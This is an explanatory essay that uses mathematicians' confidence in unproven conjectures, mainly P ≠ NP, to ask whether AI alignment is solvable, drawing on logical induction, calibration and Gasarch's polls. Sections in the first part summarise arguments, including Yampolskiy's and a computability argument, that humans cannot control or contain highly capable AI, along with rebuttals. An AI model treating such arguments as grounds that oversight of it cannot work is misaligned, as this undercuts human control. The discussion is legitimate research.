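# What mathematicians' confidence in unproven conjectures can teach about whether AI alignment is solvable

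## The question and the ideas it needs

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that somebody has proposed as true but nobody has yet proved or refuted. Mathematicians hold some conjectures with great confidence, sometimes for a century or more, and when someone finds a proof or a counterexample, anyone can check whether they were right. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how the prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers, remained unresolved for 167 years until a proof arrived in November 2026.

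P ≠ NP is an unproven conjecture in complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much work a computer must do to solve a problem. It says roughly that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast method of solution. Most complexity theorists are nearly sure it is true, and large majorities say so when polled. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) holds that P ≠ NP is true but expects no proof in this lifetime "by man or machine". Fortnow believes the conjecture because a fast method for finding a solution among mostly unstructured possibilities doesn't seem possible, but acknowledges that this is not a proof.

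AI alignment means making an AI system reliably act on intended goals and values, including when the system is more capable than the people overseeing it. Here too nobody has a generally accepted proof, in either direction, but the beliefs are all over the place. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, whom Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes, treats the problem as solvable and not yet solved. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks otherwise. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, points out that no one has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that humans can control highly capable AI, and goes on to argue that they can't. (Yampolskiy's "control" is broader than alignment, which the paper treats as the most studied route to it.)

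Complexity theorists and alignment researchers both lack a proof, but only the complexity theorists have something close to a consensus. The complexity theorists must therefore be relying on weaker evidence. The questions are what that evidence is, how often mathematicians have been wrong when they relied on it, and whether anything like it exists for alignment.

### P, NP and a dinner party

Suppose you are inviting Ann, Ben and Cal to dinner, under four conditions. At least one of them must come, and at least one must stay away. Ann and Ben come together or not at all, and the same goes for Ben and Cal. Is there a guest list that meets all four conditions?

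There are only eight possible lists, so you could try them all. None works, because the last two conditions require all three guests to do the same thing and the first two rule that out. Without the condition about Ben and Cal, the answer changes, since Ann and Ben can come while Cal stays at home.

This is a case of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Writing A for "Ann comes" and so on, the original puzzle is

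(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or not C) and (not A or B) and (A or not B) and (not B or C) and (B or not C).

Each bracket has at most three entries, a restricted form that computer scientists call 3SAT. The example comes from *P ?= NP*, Aaronson's (2017) long survey of the problem, with guests in place of variables.

With three guests the search is trivial, but each extra guest doubles the number of possible lists. Twenty guests give about a million lists, and 300 give roughly 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking a *proposed* list stays easy even with 300 guests, because you only have to go through the conditions one by one and see whether the list meets them.

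NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence (here, the guest list) that a computer can check quickly. P is the class of problems that a computer can *solve* quickly, without any help. In both definitions, "quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps must stay below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. For n = 300, n³ is 27 million steps, which a laptop can do in an instant, while 2^n is the impossibly large number above.

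Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can find the answer unaided doesn't need the evidence. The open question is whether the two classes are the same. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. Its short introduction, *P vs NP*, describes choosing 100 students for a dormitory from 400 applicants when the dean has listed pairs who can't live together. No future civilization could try every combination, but the institute notes that the difficulty may only reflect the programmer's lack of ingenuity.

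Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently formulated the question of whether P = NP in 1971. By the Cook–Levin theorem, a polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT would yield one for every other problem in NP, so P = NP if and only if such an algorithm exists.

The formal statement can be true while the practical one is false, and vice versa. Fortnow observes that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. P ≠ NP might also hold while existing software solves the cases people care about well.

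### Existence claims and impossibility claims

P = NP is an existence claim (something with a certain property exists), and P ≠ NP is an impossibility claim (nothing with that property exists). People settle these two kinds of claim in different ways, which is easier to see in simpler examples.

One example is enough to prove that some whole number is a sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. The number 1729 is both 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³, and anyone can check the sums. But testing fractions one by one can't prove that no fraction squared equals 2, because there are infinitely many of them. The proof has to cover every fraction at once. Suppose (a/b)² = 2, with a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a is even, say a = 2c. Substituting gives b² = 2c², so b is even too, which contradicts the assumption that a/b is in lowest terms.

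A single efficient algorithm for an NP-complete problem would prove P = NP, but proving P ≠ NP requires ruling out every such algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Fortnow writes that a proof would have to show that every possible setting of a neural network's weights fails on a hard problem, and then do the same for the infinitely many other kinds of efficient program.

Existence claims aren't necessarily easier to prove, because an existence claim can include a claim about every case. The algorithm has to give the right answer on all formulas and never take too long, and running it on a million formulas doesn't verify that.

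A trick of Levin's, which Aaronson describes in a footnote, illustrates the point. The procedure lists all possible computer programs, then runs the first for one step, the first two for two steps each, the first three for three steps each, and so on, checking whether any output is a valid solution to the problem. If P = NP, some program on the list solves the problem quickly, and running the others slows the procedure by only a polynomial factor. So if P = NP, we already have an algorithm that finds a solution in polynomial time whenever there is one, but we have no proof that it does. The factor is so enormous that the algorithm would be useless in practice. Mathematicians can also sometimes prove that an algorithm exists without being able to write it down, although Aaronson counts only a few such cases in the history of computer science.

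A particular risk with impossibility claims is that people feel they know one is true long before they can prove it. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), William Gasarch, who shares a blog with Fortnow, draws on a book by David Richeson for the example of trisecting an angle with ruler and compass. For a long time people "knew", correctly, that nobody could do it, but they had no proof and no idea what a proof that a construction is impossible would look like.

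Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, drew the same distinction in passages that Yampolskiy quotes at length. He argued that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone has thought of or ever will, and that a single counterexample would refute it. He compared people who make this claim to those who declared that nobody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine or travel to the Moon. He also noted that "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that." People arguing about alignment often treat the second meaning as if it were the first.

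### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

Beliefs are easier to compare with outcomes when they are expressed as numbers. A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, written as a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the everyday idea of degrees of belief with a speaker who is sure of being alive, fairly confident of staying alive until the next conference talk, and less confident that the talk will go well.

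Someone is well calibrated if their credences match outcomes, so that about 80% of the statements they give 80% turn out true. A single belief can't show whether someone is well calibrated. A proof of P ≠ NP, for example, would not tell us whether 99% had been a better credence than 85%. Judging calibration requires a fairly large set of settled cases. Someone who gives 99% to ten conjectures and sees all ten turn out true looks well calibrated, but a person whose beliefs of that strength are right only 90% of the time would get the same result about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

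The Brier score measures the accuracy of a whole batch of credences. It is the average of the squared differences between each credence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Suppose mathematicians settle ten conjectures, and eight turn out to be true. Carla had given each of the ten a credence of 0.8, and Dev had given each 0.99.

| Forecaster | Credence in each | Squared gap, each true one | Squared gap, each false one | Brier score |
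| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carla | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.160 |
| Dev | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.196 |

Dev scores better than Carla on every true conjecture but worse overall, because the two false ones add such large penalties. Someone who answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the score for rain forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so the original score runs from 0 to 2, and halving it gives the version here. Brier's example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions. On the halved scale they score about 0.095, against 0.21 for a forecaster with no skill who said 30% each time. Getting 0.21 requires knowing only the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred among comparable past cases. A forecaster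 who can't beat that score isn't adding anything by looking at the particular case.

That no-skill forecaster is perfectly calibrated, which shows that calibration is different from accuracy. The Alignment Forum's *Calibration* entry compares a person who is 60% confident in each prediction and right 60% of the time with one who is 99% confident and right 90% of the time. The first is better calibrated, but the second is a much better guide to what is true, with a Brier score of about 0.098 against 0.24 (lower is better). Experts' opinions can therefore still be informative when they turn out to be somewhat too sure of their conjectures.

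### Alignment as an open conjecture

Alignment is solvable in principle if some method exists that makes an AI system reliably act on intended goals and values, even when the system is more capable than its overseers. This holds however much time, money and skill people would need to find the method. The exact wording matters a good deal, because "reliably" could mean in every conceivable situation or only often enough.

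The claim that alignment is solvable is an existence claim, like P = NP, because it requires some method that works across many cases. Complexity theorists are confident that the algorithm P = NP would require does not exist, so their confidence can't easily be used to support optimism about alignment. This doesn't show that alignment is impossible. A statement's logical form determines what would settle it but not whether it is true, and many existence claims are true.

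Several people have made the comparison with mathematics. Yampolskiy appeals to what he calls standard practice in computer science, which is to show that a problem does not belong to a known class of unsolvable problems before investing in a solution. This seems too strong, since people looked for fast 3SAT algorithms without any assurance that one existed. But he does treat the solvability of the control problem as an open question that somebody ought to answer.

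The fullest version is Remmelt Ellen's essay *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* Ellen recalls the mathematician David Hilbert, who spent some thirty years on a program to secure the foundations of mathematics and declared "We must know. We will know!" By then Kurt Gödel had found the first incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent system of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some statements it can neither prove nor refute. Hilbert was confident of reaching a goal that nobody could reach. Ellen warns that a founder who gives assurance that alignment is possible in principle could be making the same mistake.

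Ellen then compares engineering problems. Building a flying machine and steering a rocket to the Moon both once seemed impossible but turned out to be only very hard. Clever people also spent centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines, which are impossible. Ellen grants that safe AI could belong to either group.

This is a useful warning, but it doesn't give a probability. Flight and perpetual motion are famous *because* of how they turned out, and a base rate would need a list of problems chosen without regard to outcome. The two cases also looked different well before they were settled, since people could see birds fly but had never seen anything run forever without a supply of energy. Evidence like the birds would be useful for alignment, and people do offer it. Ellen (2025), in *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, reports hearing that humans are generally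 intelligent and can align with other humans. Ellen calls such analogies loose, with some justification, because humans who get along mostly have similar abilities, and the hard case is a system more capable than its overseers.

Mathematics also offers a comparison that favors the optimists. One paper used computability theory to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence, relying on the fact that no procedure can decide how an *arbitrary* program will behave. Engineers, however, work with particular programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group at Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every statement.

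Some people reject the comparison. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens waiting for the solution to alignment to waiting for a paper called "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". If alignment is an ongoing task like geopolitical stability, it is never settled, and "alignment is solvable" is not definite enough to assign a probability to. This objection is strong against the loose phrase "solving alignment", but weaker against the claim that a method with a particular property exists, provided someone can say exactly what that property is.

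## How a statement that is already true or false can have a probability

P ≠ NP is either true or false, and chance doesn't determine which. Someone who gives it a credence of 0.9 is describing their own ignorance, but standard probability theory doesn't allow such a credence.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons you might not know what a computer is about to output. You might know the program but not its input, which could depend on a coin toss you didn't see. Or you might know everything about the program but not have worked through it, for example if it reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. You can work out the digit just by thinking, but not how the coin landed. Not knowing the digit is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things you already accept. Doubt about a conjecture is usually of this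 kind.

### Certainty in three lines

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives three rules for assigning probabilities to statements coherently. A trivially true statement has probability 1. Equivalent statements have equal probabilities. For any statements A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Suppose a reasoner fully accepts some axioms, such as those of arithmetic, and T is any theorem that follows from them. Then:

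1. P(⊤) = 1, by the first rule.
2. P(T) = P(⊤) = 1, because T is equivalent to ⊤ given the axioms.
3. P(not T) = 0, because putting A = ⊤ and B = T in the third rule gives P(T) + P(not T) = 1.

A coherent reasoner must be certain of every statement that the axioms prove, even if nobody has found the proof. Such a reasoner would have been certain of Fermat's last theorem (that no two positive cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power) long before mathematicians proved it in 1994. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. The rules allow doubt about statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, but not about a conjecture that somebody will prove next year.

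Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for revising a credence on new evidence, also stops working. The rule is P(C given E) = P(E given C) × P(C) / P(E). If the evidence E is a theorem, then P(E) and P(E given C) are both 1, and the credence in C doesn't change. Yet mathematicians do treat theorems as evidence. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2.

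The philosopher David Corfield, in a comment below Yuan's post, shows how the arithmetic works again once a reasoner may doubt things that follow from the axioms. Suppose you are 50% sure of a formula you have worked out for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. You know the area of a flat ring, but you haven't noticed that your formula should give this area when the height is zero. A friend tells you that it does. A correct formula was certain to pass this test. If you thought there was a 10% chance that your formula was wrong and would pass anyway, your credence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. The example leaves open where the 50% and the 10% come from.

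### Good, Hacking and the cost of thinking

The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence that a limited reasoner could achieve. In his account, probabilities can change through thought alone. In chess, for example, the rules and the position already determine the result of perfect play, but a player's estimate of the chances can shift during ten minutes of analysis in which no piece moves.

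*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 1967) discusses a puzzle about betting on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. This is because the theory requires that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every true claim about the digits of π, the bettor must be as sure of the right digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Hacking proposed that the rule apply only once the reasoner has established the implication.

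This makes it legitimate to be unsure, but it doesn't determine how unsure to be. Someone who had done no computing could assign a 99% probability to the digit being a 7, for no reason, without violating any implication they knew about.

### A market in mathematical statements

The traditional argument for the probability rules is about bets. If your credence in a statement is 0.7, you should be willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. If your credences break the rules, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that you would accept one by one but that together are certain to lose you money. In mathematics this argument proves too much, as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted, because a bookmaker can guarantee you a loss just by knowing one logical fact that you don't. Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence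 Research Institute, kept the bets but limited the bookmaker's computing power.

"Logical Induction" describes a market that opens once a day, forever. Every statement in some formal language has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price each day is that day's credence in the statement. The list of proven theorems grows a little each day, as it would if mathematicians were submitting machine-checked proofs to a public database.

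Each trader is a computer program that takes the day's number and the price history as input and outputs buy and sell orders. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n stays below some fixed power of n, which is the same polynomial standard that defines P.

On a given day, a trader's holdings have a value under each way of labeling statements true or false that is logically consistent with the theorems listed so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed floor but have no ceiling, which means the trader makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

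Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one every day. If the statement is proved on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. From then on, each share is worth a dollar, so the trader makes 50 cents a day forever and the market fails the criterion.

A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the list contains a proof that at least one of A and B is true, while shares in A cost 20 cents and shares in B cost 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10. This works even if neither A nor B is ever proved individually.

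The paper's main result is that an algorithm can compute prices that meet the criterion. The algorithm works down a list of the efficient traders, adding more of them each day to one combined giant trader. It gives traders further down the list less weight and holds each to a budget. On day n it searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. These gains can never total more than a dollar (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on), so the giant trader can't exploit the market. Because of how the giant trader is built, it could exploit the market if any efficient trader could, so none of them can.

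Such prices always exist if each trader's orders change continuously with the price. Without that condition, a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it was 50 cents or more, so it would trade at every price.

### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Suppose a computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does, and it takes longer and longer to run as its input n grows. Running the program on a particular n proves that the output for that n is 0, 1 or 2, but this soon becomes too slow to be practical. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for large enough n, a logical inductor still prices the statement about input n close to $1 by day n, however long the proof takes. If prices kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and start again, never risking more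 than a dollar.

"Logical Induction" compares this to the rigorous mathematician G. H. Hardy dealing with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced brilliant formulas, often without proofs. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one long before proving it.

The digits of π are harder, because the true statements of the form "this digit is a 7" follow no pattern that anyone can quickly compute. Yuan asks for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit and expects most readers to give each possibility about 10%, even though the digit isn't random. A logical inductor also arrives at about 10%. For each day n, take a digit so far out that no efficient trader can compute it by then. (Garrabrant and colleagues choose the positions with the fast-growing Ackermann function.) Suppose shares in "this digit is a 7" keep selling for 15 cents, and about a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader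 who sells these shares gains an average of 5 cents on each, and can keep doing so forever at limited risk by limiting the number of bets open at once. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, and it stays near there until a computation settles the digit and the price moves to $0 or $1.

The theorem applies only if the digits look random to every efficient trader, including traders who use the market's prices to choose when to bet. This assumption is plausible for π, and the 10% depends on it.

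### No number for one conjecture today

A logical inductor's guarantees all concern the long run, so someone who ran the algorithm for a year and then looked up the price of P ≠ NP would learn very little. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you set every price on the 23rd day to zero. The same is true for any finite number of days, so the criterion doesn't constrain the price on any particular day.

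No one can compute in general how long to wait for a good price, because a formula for the waiting time would give a procedure for deciding which statements are theorems, and no such procedure exists. The algorithm also has no way to direct its computation at a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its inventors say it isn't meant for practical use.

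Kurt Gödel thought some of these probabilities could be found. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) quotes his example, the claim that for every n, at least one digit other than 0 lies between the nth and n²th digits of π. Gödel held that the probability of this claim converges to 1 as one checks larger and larger n. George Boolos asked for which n the probability would pass 0.999, and wondered whether that question even makes sense. Logical induction doesn't answer Boolos's question, and it partly contradicts Gödel. If the general claim is true but can't be proved from the axioms, the probability that logical induction assigns to it settles below 1, no matter how many cases people check.

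In the discussion under Yuan's post, Corfield complained that the paper offers little on what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture. Corfield thinks much of that belief comes from analogies between areas of mathematics. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that if mathematicians have an efficient procedure for drawing such analogies accurately, a trader could use it too, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' judgments. This is correct, but it is another claim about the long run. It doesn't help anyone decide which analogies to trust now, so it doesn't answer Corfield's complaint about judging a single conjecture.

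### Frege's objection

Some people doubt that such probabilities mean anything. In 1884 the logician Gottlob Frege wrote that mathematics is poorly suited to induction because it lacks the uniformity that makes induction reliable elsewhere. Ravens share a common ancestry, which is a reason to expect the next one to be black too, but nothing comparable connects one even number to the next. MacFie makes the point in statistical terms, arguing that the truth values of mathematical statements, even similar ones, aren't independent draws from a single distribution, because each statement is a different object and we can tell them apart.

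MacFie answers this by modeling the reasoner's limits. Someone who can't compute a distant digit of π has no reason to favor any of the ten possible digits, so they should give each a probability of 10%. If they learn only that the digit is odd, their credence that it is 7 should rise to 20%, and if they compute the digit, that credence should become 0% or 100%. The digit never changes, but each credence is reasonable given what the person has worked out.

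This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it has a price.

 

MacFie assesses methods of assigning credences across a whole class of statements, with some assumption about how often each kind comes up, because a credence can't be good or bad for a single statement. The best credence for a true statement is 1. For example, a one-line program that prints the correct verdict on P ≠ NP is perfectly efficient, although nobody knows which verdict it prints.

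A probability based on how often similar conjectures have turned out true can depend on which conjectures count as similar. P ≠ NP is a famous conjecture, a conjecture in complexity theory and an impossibility claim, and these three kinds of conjecture may have turned out true at different rates. Having to choose among these reference classes makes the probability partly subjective. The mathematician George Pólya suspected that two people with similar expertise could treat the same evidence differently.

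The mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagined a paper from around 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999. Subjectivity is awkward for this proposal, since MacFie suggests that such a result might be useful only if the probability were objective. Doubts also accumulate when mathematicians build long chains of results. If a thousand independent steps each have a credence of 0.999, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37%.

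### What a limited observer can work out

Limited observers can often do better than "one in ten." In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, Barak considers a network that contains a hidden clique, a group whose members are all linked to each other. The network determines whether member 17 belongs to the clique, but finding the clique may take far more computing power than you have.

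Suppose a network of 10,000 people contains a hidden clique of 91 who are all linked to each other, and every other pair has a 50% chance of being linked. With no further information, the credence that person 17 is in the clique should be 91/10,000, or about 0.9%. Counting links is quick. People outside the clique have about 5,000 links, give or take 50, and clique members average about 45 more. If person 17 turns out to have 5,100 links, a count roughly four times as likely for a member as for a non-member, the credence should rise to about 3.6%. If persons 17 and 27 aren't linked, the credence that both are members should be zero. An observer with more time could count triangles and larger patterns, and one with unlimited time would find the clique and end with a credence of 0 or 1.

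Barak requires such credences to be consistent with whatever the observer can infer with little computation. They must also be calibrated, meaning that they match the true frequency on average over many networks of the same kind. An observer who ignores the links and says 0.9% for everybody is calibrated, just like the rain forecaster who says 30% every day. A skilled observer uses whatever structure they can feasibly extract and treats only the rest as random. Barak notes that mathematicians use random models of the primes in the same way.

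Barak's title mentions unicorns because a limited observer may have to assign probabilities to claims about something that doesn't exist. Suppose someone lied and the network contains no hidden clique. An observer who can't tell still has to give some probability to person 17 being in it, which is like estimating the chance that a unicorn has blue eyes. Complexity theorists do something similar when they discuss how slow an algorithm for 3SAT might be if P = NP, which few of them believe. Barak writes that a full theory of such beliefs is still waiting to be discovered.

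### Calibration over many statements

We can still score credences about mathematics. Suppose your credence in a conjecture is 0.8 and you report some number x. Your expected Brier score is 0.8(1 − x)² + 0.2x², which is lowest when x = 0.8, so you do best by reporting your true credence. The calculation uses only your uncertainty and doesn't require the conjecture to be random.

The score is still informative only over many statements, because on a single true conjecture someone who recklessly assigned it probability 1 beats everyone who was more careful. It also matters who chooses the statements. MacFie points out that if an opponent picked them to make you score badly, the safest policy would be to answer 0.5 every time unless you could solve the problems exactly.

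Even a large batch of statements can give a misleading picture of a reasoner's calibration if many of them depend on the same fact. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence in which the first statement depends on whether one very distant digit of π is even, the next ten all depend on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. Giving each statement 50% is the best a limited reasoner can do. But if the block of a thousand is true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 statements are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated despite having made no mistake.

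Real conjectures also come in clusters. Mathematicians have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then X is true," so a proof of the hypothesis would prove all of those conclusions at once. Someone who had assigned a 90% probability to each of a hundred of them would then have a hundred correct predictions but only about one independent test.

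## How sure complexity theorists are that P ≠ NP

William Gasarch has asked complexity theorists three times whether they think P ≠ NP. Nobody can check how accurate their confidence is until the question is settled.

### Three polls

For the earliest poll, Gasarch spent six months posting to theory newsgroups and emailing theorists whose addresses he happened to have. *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002) reported exactly 100 replies, written in the respondents' own words. Nine respondents thought P = NP. Most of the nine were respected in the field, all knew they were in a minority, and a few said they had taken the position just to be contrary. Another four thought the question was independent, meaning that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, and 22 offered no opinion.

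Ten years later, in *I am conducting a NEW POLL on P vs NP*, Gasarch (2011) again asked for answers by email. Of the more than 200 people he approached, 152 replied. In 2018 he switched to an online form with boxes for yes and no, which 124 people filled in. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Gasarch, 2019) compares all three polls and dates each by its year of publication.

| Poll | Replies | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Neither | P ≠ NP among those who took a side |
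| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | 100 | 61 (61%) | 9 (9%) | 30% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 (83%) | 12 (8%) | 9% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 (88%) | 15 (12%) | 0% | 88% |

(Gasarch's column gives 9% for the P = NP camp in 2012, but 12 out of 152 is 8%. His blog post about the 2019 poll rounds the 88% down to "about 80%", and other people have repeated the lower figure.)

The share of respondents who believed P ≠ NP rose from 61% to 88% in 17 years mostly because respondents who took no side disappeared. Among those who took a side, the share hardly changed. The switch to a yes/no question can't be the main reason they disappeared, because most were already gone by 2012, when people still answered in free text. Gasarch guesses that the field has matured, though he admits that calling "don't know" immature may reveal his own bias.

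Gasarch wrote in 2019 that he or a robot might run another poll if the question was still open in ten years. No fourth poll seems to have appeared, so all the poll results predate the AI-produced proofs of 2026.

### The people who had worked on it

Gasarch also separated the respondents he knew to have thought seriously about P versus NP, using his own judgment to select them (Gasarch 2019, *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now!*). The table gives the share who agreed with each statement.

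| Statement | Everyone | Experts | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P ≠ NP | 88% | 99% | 87% |
| P = BPP | 65% | 98% | 60% |
| Graph isomorphism is in P | 48% | 70% | 40% |
| Factoring is in P | 35% | 31% | 35% |

BPP is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly if it can make random choices and is allowed occasional errors. If P = BPP, every problem in this class can also be solved quickly without randomness or errors. Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their members. Factoring means breaking a whole number into primes, and some widely used encryption relies on this being hard.

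There can't have been a hundred experts among the respondents, so "99%" probably means everyone in a group of about a dozen. On factoring, the experts split 31% yes, 62% no and 7% don't know, which is close to 4, 8 and 1 out of 13 people. Thirteen also fits the P ≠ NP results. If all 13 experts chose P ≠ NP, the 15 dissenters were 13.5% of the other 111 respondents, which matches the reported figure for non-experts. Agreement in such a small group is still informative, because if only 80% of such experts believed P ≠ NP, 13 chosen at random would all believe it about one time in 18. But these 13 weren't chosen at random, and in the same column Gasarch lists Moshe Vardi, Donald Knuth, Richard Lipton and Emanuele Viola as serious people who think P = NP.

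Some of the votes for P = NP look careless. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of problem classes that extends NP, and if P = NP, it collapses, meaning that every class in it equals P. Of the ten people who answered P = NP and also answered a question about the hierarchy, two said that it doesn't collapse. Two people also said that P = NP but that satisfiability has no polynomial-sized circuits, which is impossible too. Gasarch thinks they were confused.

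Among all respondents, 85% said the hierarchy doesn't collapse and 91% said satisfiability has no such circuits. Many of the commenters added that they were much less confident of this than of P ≠ NP. Both claims imply P ≠ NP, so less confidence is what the probability rules require. The yes/no boxes had no room for that difference, and the 91% is actually higher than the 88% for P ≠ NP. (Fewer people answered the circuit question.)

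### Why 88% of the votes isn't a credence of 0.88

Suppose everyone votes for whichever answer they think more likely. Here are two imaginary fields that would both have produced Gasarch's 2019 result.

| | Credence of the 109 who vote P ≠ NP | Credence of the 15 who vote P = NP | Share of votes for P ≠ NP | Average credence in P ≠ NP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hesitant field | 0.60 | 0.40 | 88% | 0.58 |
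| Confident field | 0.99 | 0.40 | 88% | 0.92 |

If all 124 people had given P ≠ NP a probability of 0.60, the vote would have been unanimous. A poll like this counts how many people are on each side of 0.5 but doesn't measure how far from it they are.

The poll's form also affects how the answers split. In 2012 only 13 people answered the question about P = BPP, and all of them said yes. In 2019, with boxes to tick, 94 people answered and 33 of them said no. Gasarch knew of no new evidence against P = BPP, and none of his friends believed the two classes were different. He suspected that the form had led people to vote even if they didn't really know, and that more of the respondents were non-experts.

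Respondents also selected themselves. The call for the 2018 poll, *Soliciting answers for THIRD survey about P vs NP* (Gasarch, 2018), was a blog post with a link that any reader could follow. Of the 94 people who gave their highest degree, 61 had a doctorate. It's hard to say which way self-selection biases the result. People with an unusual opinion might be more likely to reply, but people who find P versus NP boring, and so are less likely to reply, might be the ones with doubts.

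The votes also aren't independent, which is a bigger difficulty. Suppose each respondent independently has a 60% chance of picking the right answer, whichever it is. If we start from even odds, each vote for P ≠ NP multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. With 109 votes to 15, the odds come to 1.5^94, or about 4 × 10^16 to 1. A poll of 124 people doesn't justify that much confidence. If the votes came from only five independent lines of thought, with four in favor and one against, the odds would be 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a credence of 0.77.

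Real complexity theorists are probably closer to the five than to the 124, because they learn from the same textbooks and a fairly small number of teachers, and have all heard the same arguments. Richard Karp, who showed in the 1970s that many familiar problems are NP-complete, said in the 2002 poll that his only evidence for P ≠ NP was that all attempts to find fast algorithms had failed. Anyone else who relies on those failures adds no new evidence.

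Belief in P = BPP shows how a single argument can change almost everyone's mind. *My Answers to My P vs NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2019) reports that around 1985 most of the field thought P and BPP were different. Then Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson showed that if certain problems are hard enough, their hardness can replace random coin flips, and the field came to believe that P = BPP. Experts now almost all believe this largely because of that line of work, so its reliability matters much more than the number of people who accept it.

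### A knock at 3 a.m.

Gasarch noticed that most theorists hold three opinions. They think that P ≠ NP, that if P = NP, a clever trick could reveal it tomorrow, and that if P ≠ NP, a proof is a very long way off. These opinions are consistent, but if you learn only that somebody has settled the question, the first is a reason to expect the answer is P ≠ NP, while the other two are reasons to expect P = NP.

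Gasarch therefore asked the people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine a knock on the door at 3 a.m. from Alexander Razborov, Avi Wigderson and Andrew Yao, or three other sages they trusted. The visitors announce that somebody has resolved P versus NP, then run off without saying which way it went. Asked what they would think the answer was, 72 of the 89 people who replied stuck with P ≠ NP and 17 switched to P = NP, which Gasarch rounds to 80% and 20%.

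Gasarch wrote that he would have switched to believing P = NP, cancelled his credit cards and gone back to sleep. He had applied the same test to himself in *My response to the Gasarch P vs NP poll* (Computational Complexity, 2011), where he said he was more convinced that a proof of P ≠ NP would be hard than that P ≠ NP was true. He was surprised that so few others switched.

Switching doesn't mean that you were unsure before the knock. Let p be your credence in P ≠ NP when you go to bed. Let a be the chance that news of a solution arrives tonight if P ≠ NP, and b the chance that it arrives tonight if P = NP. After the knock, the odds of P ≠ NP against P = NP are

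p × a to (1 − p) × b.

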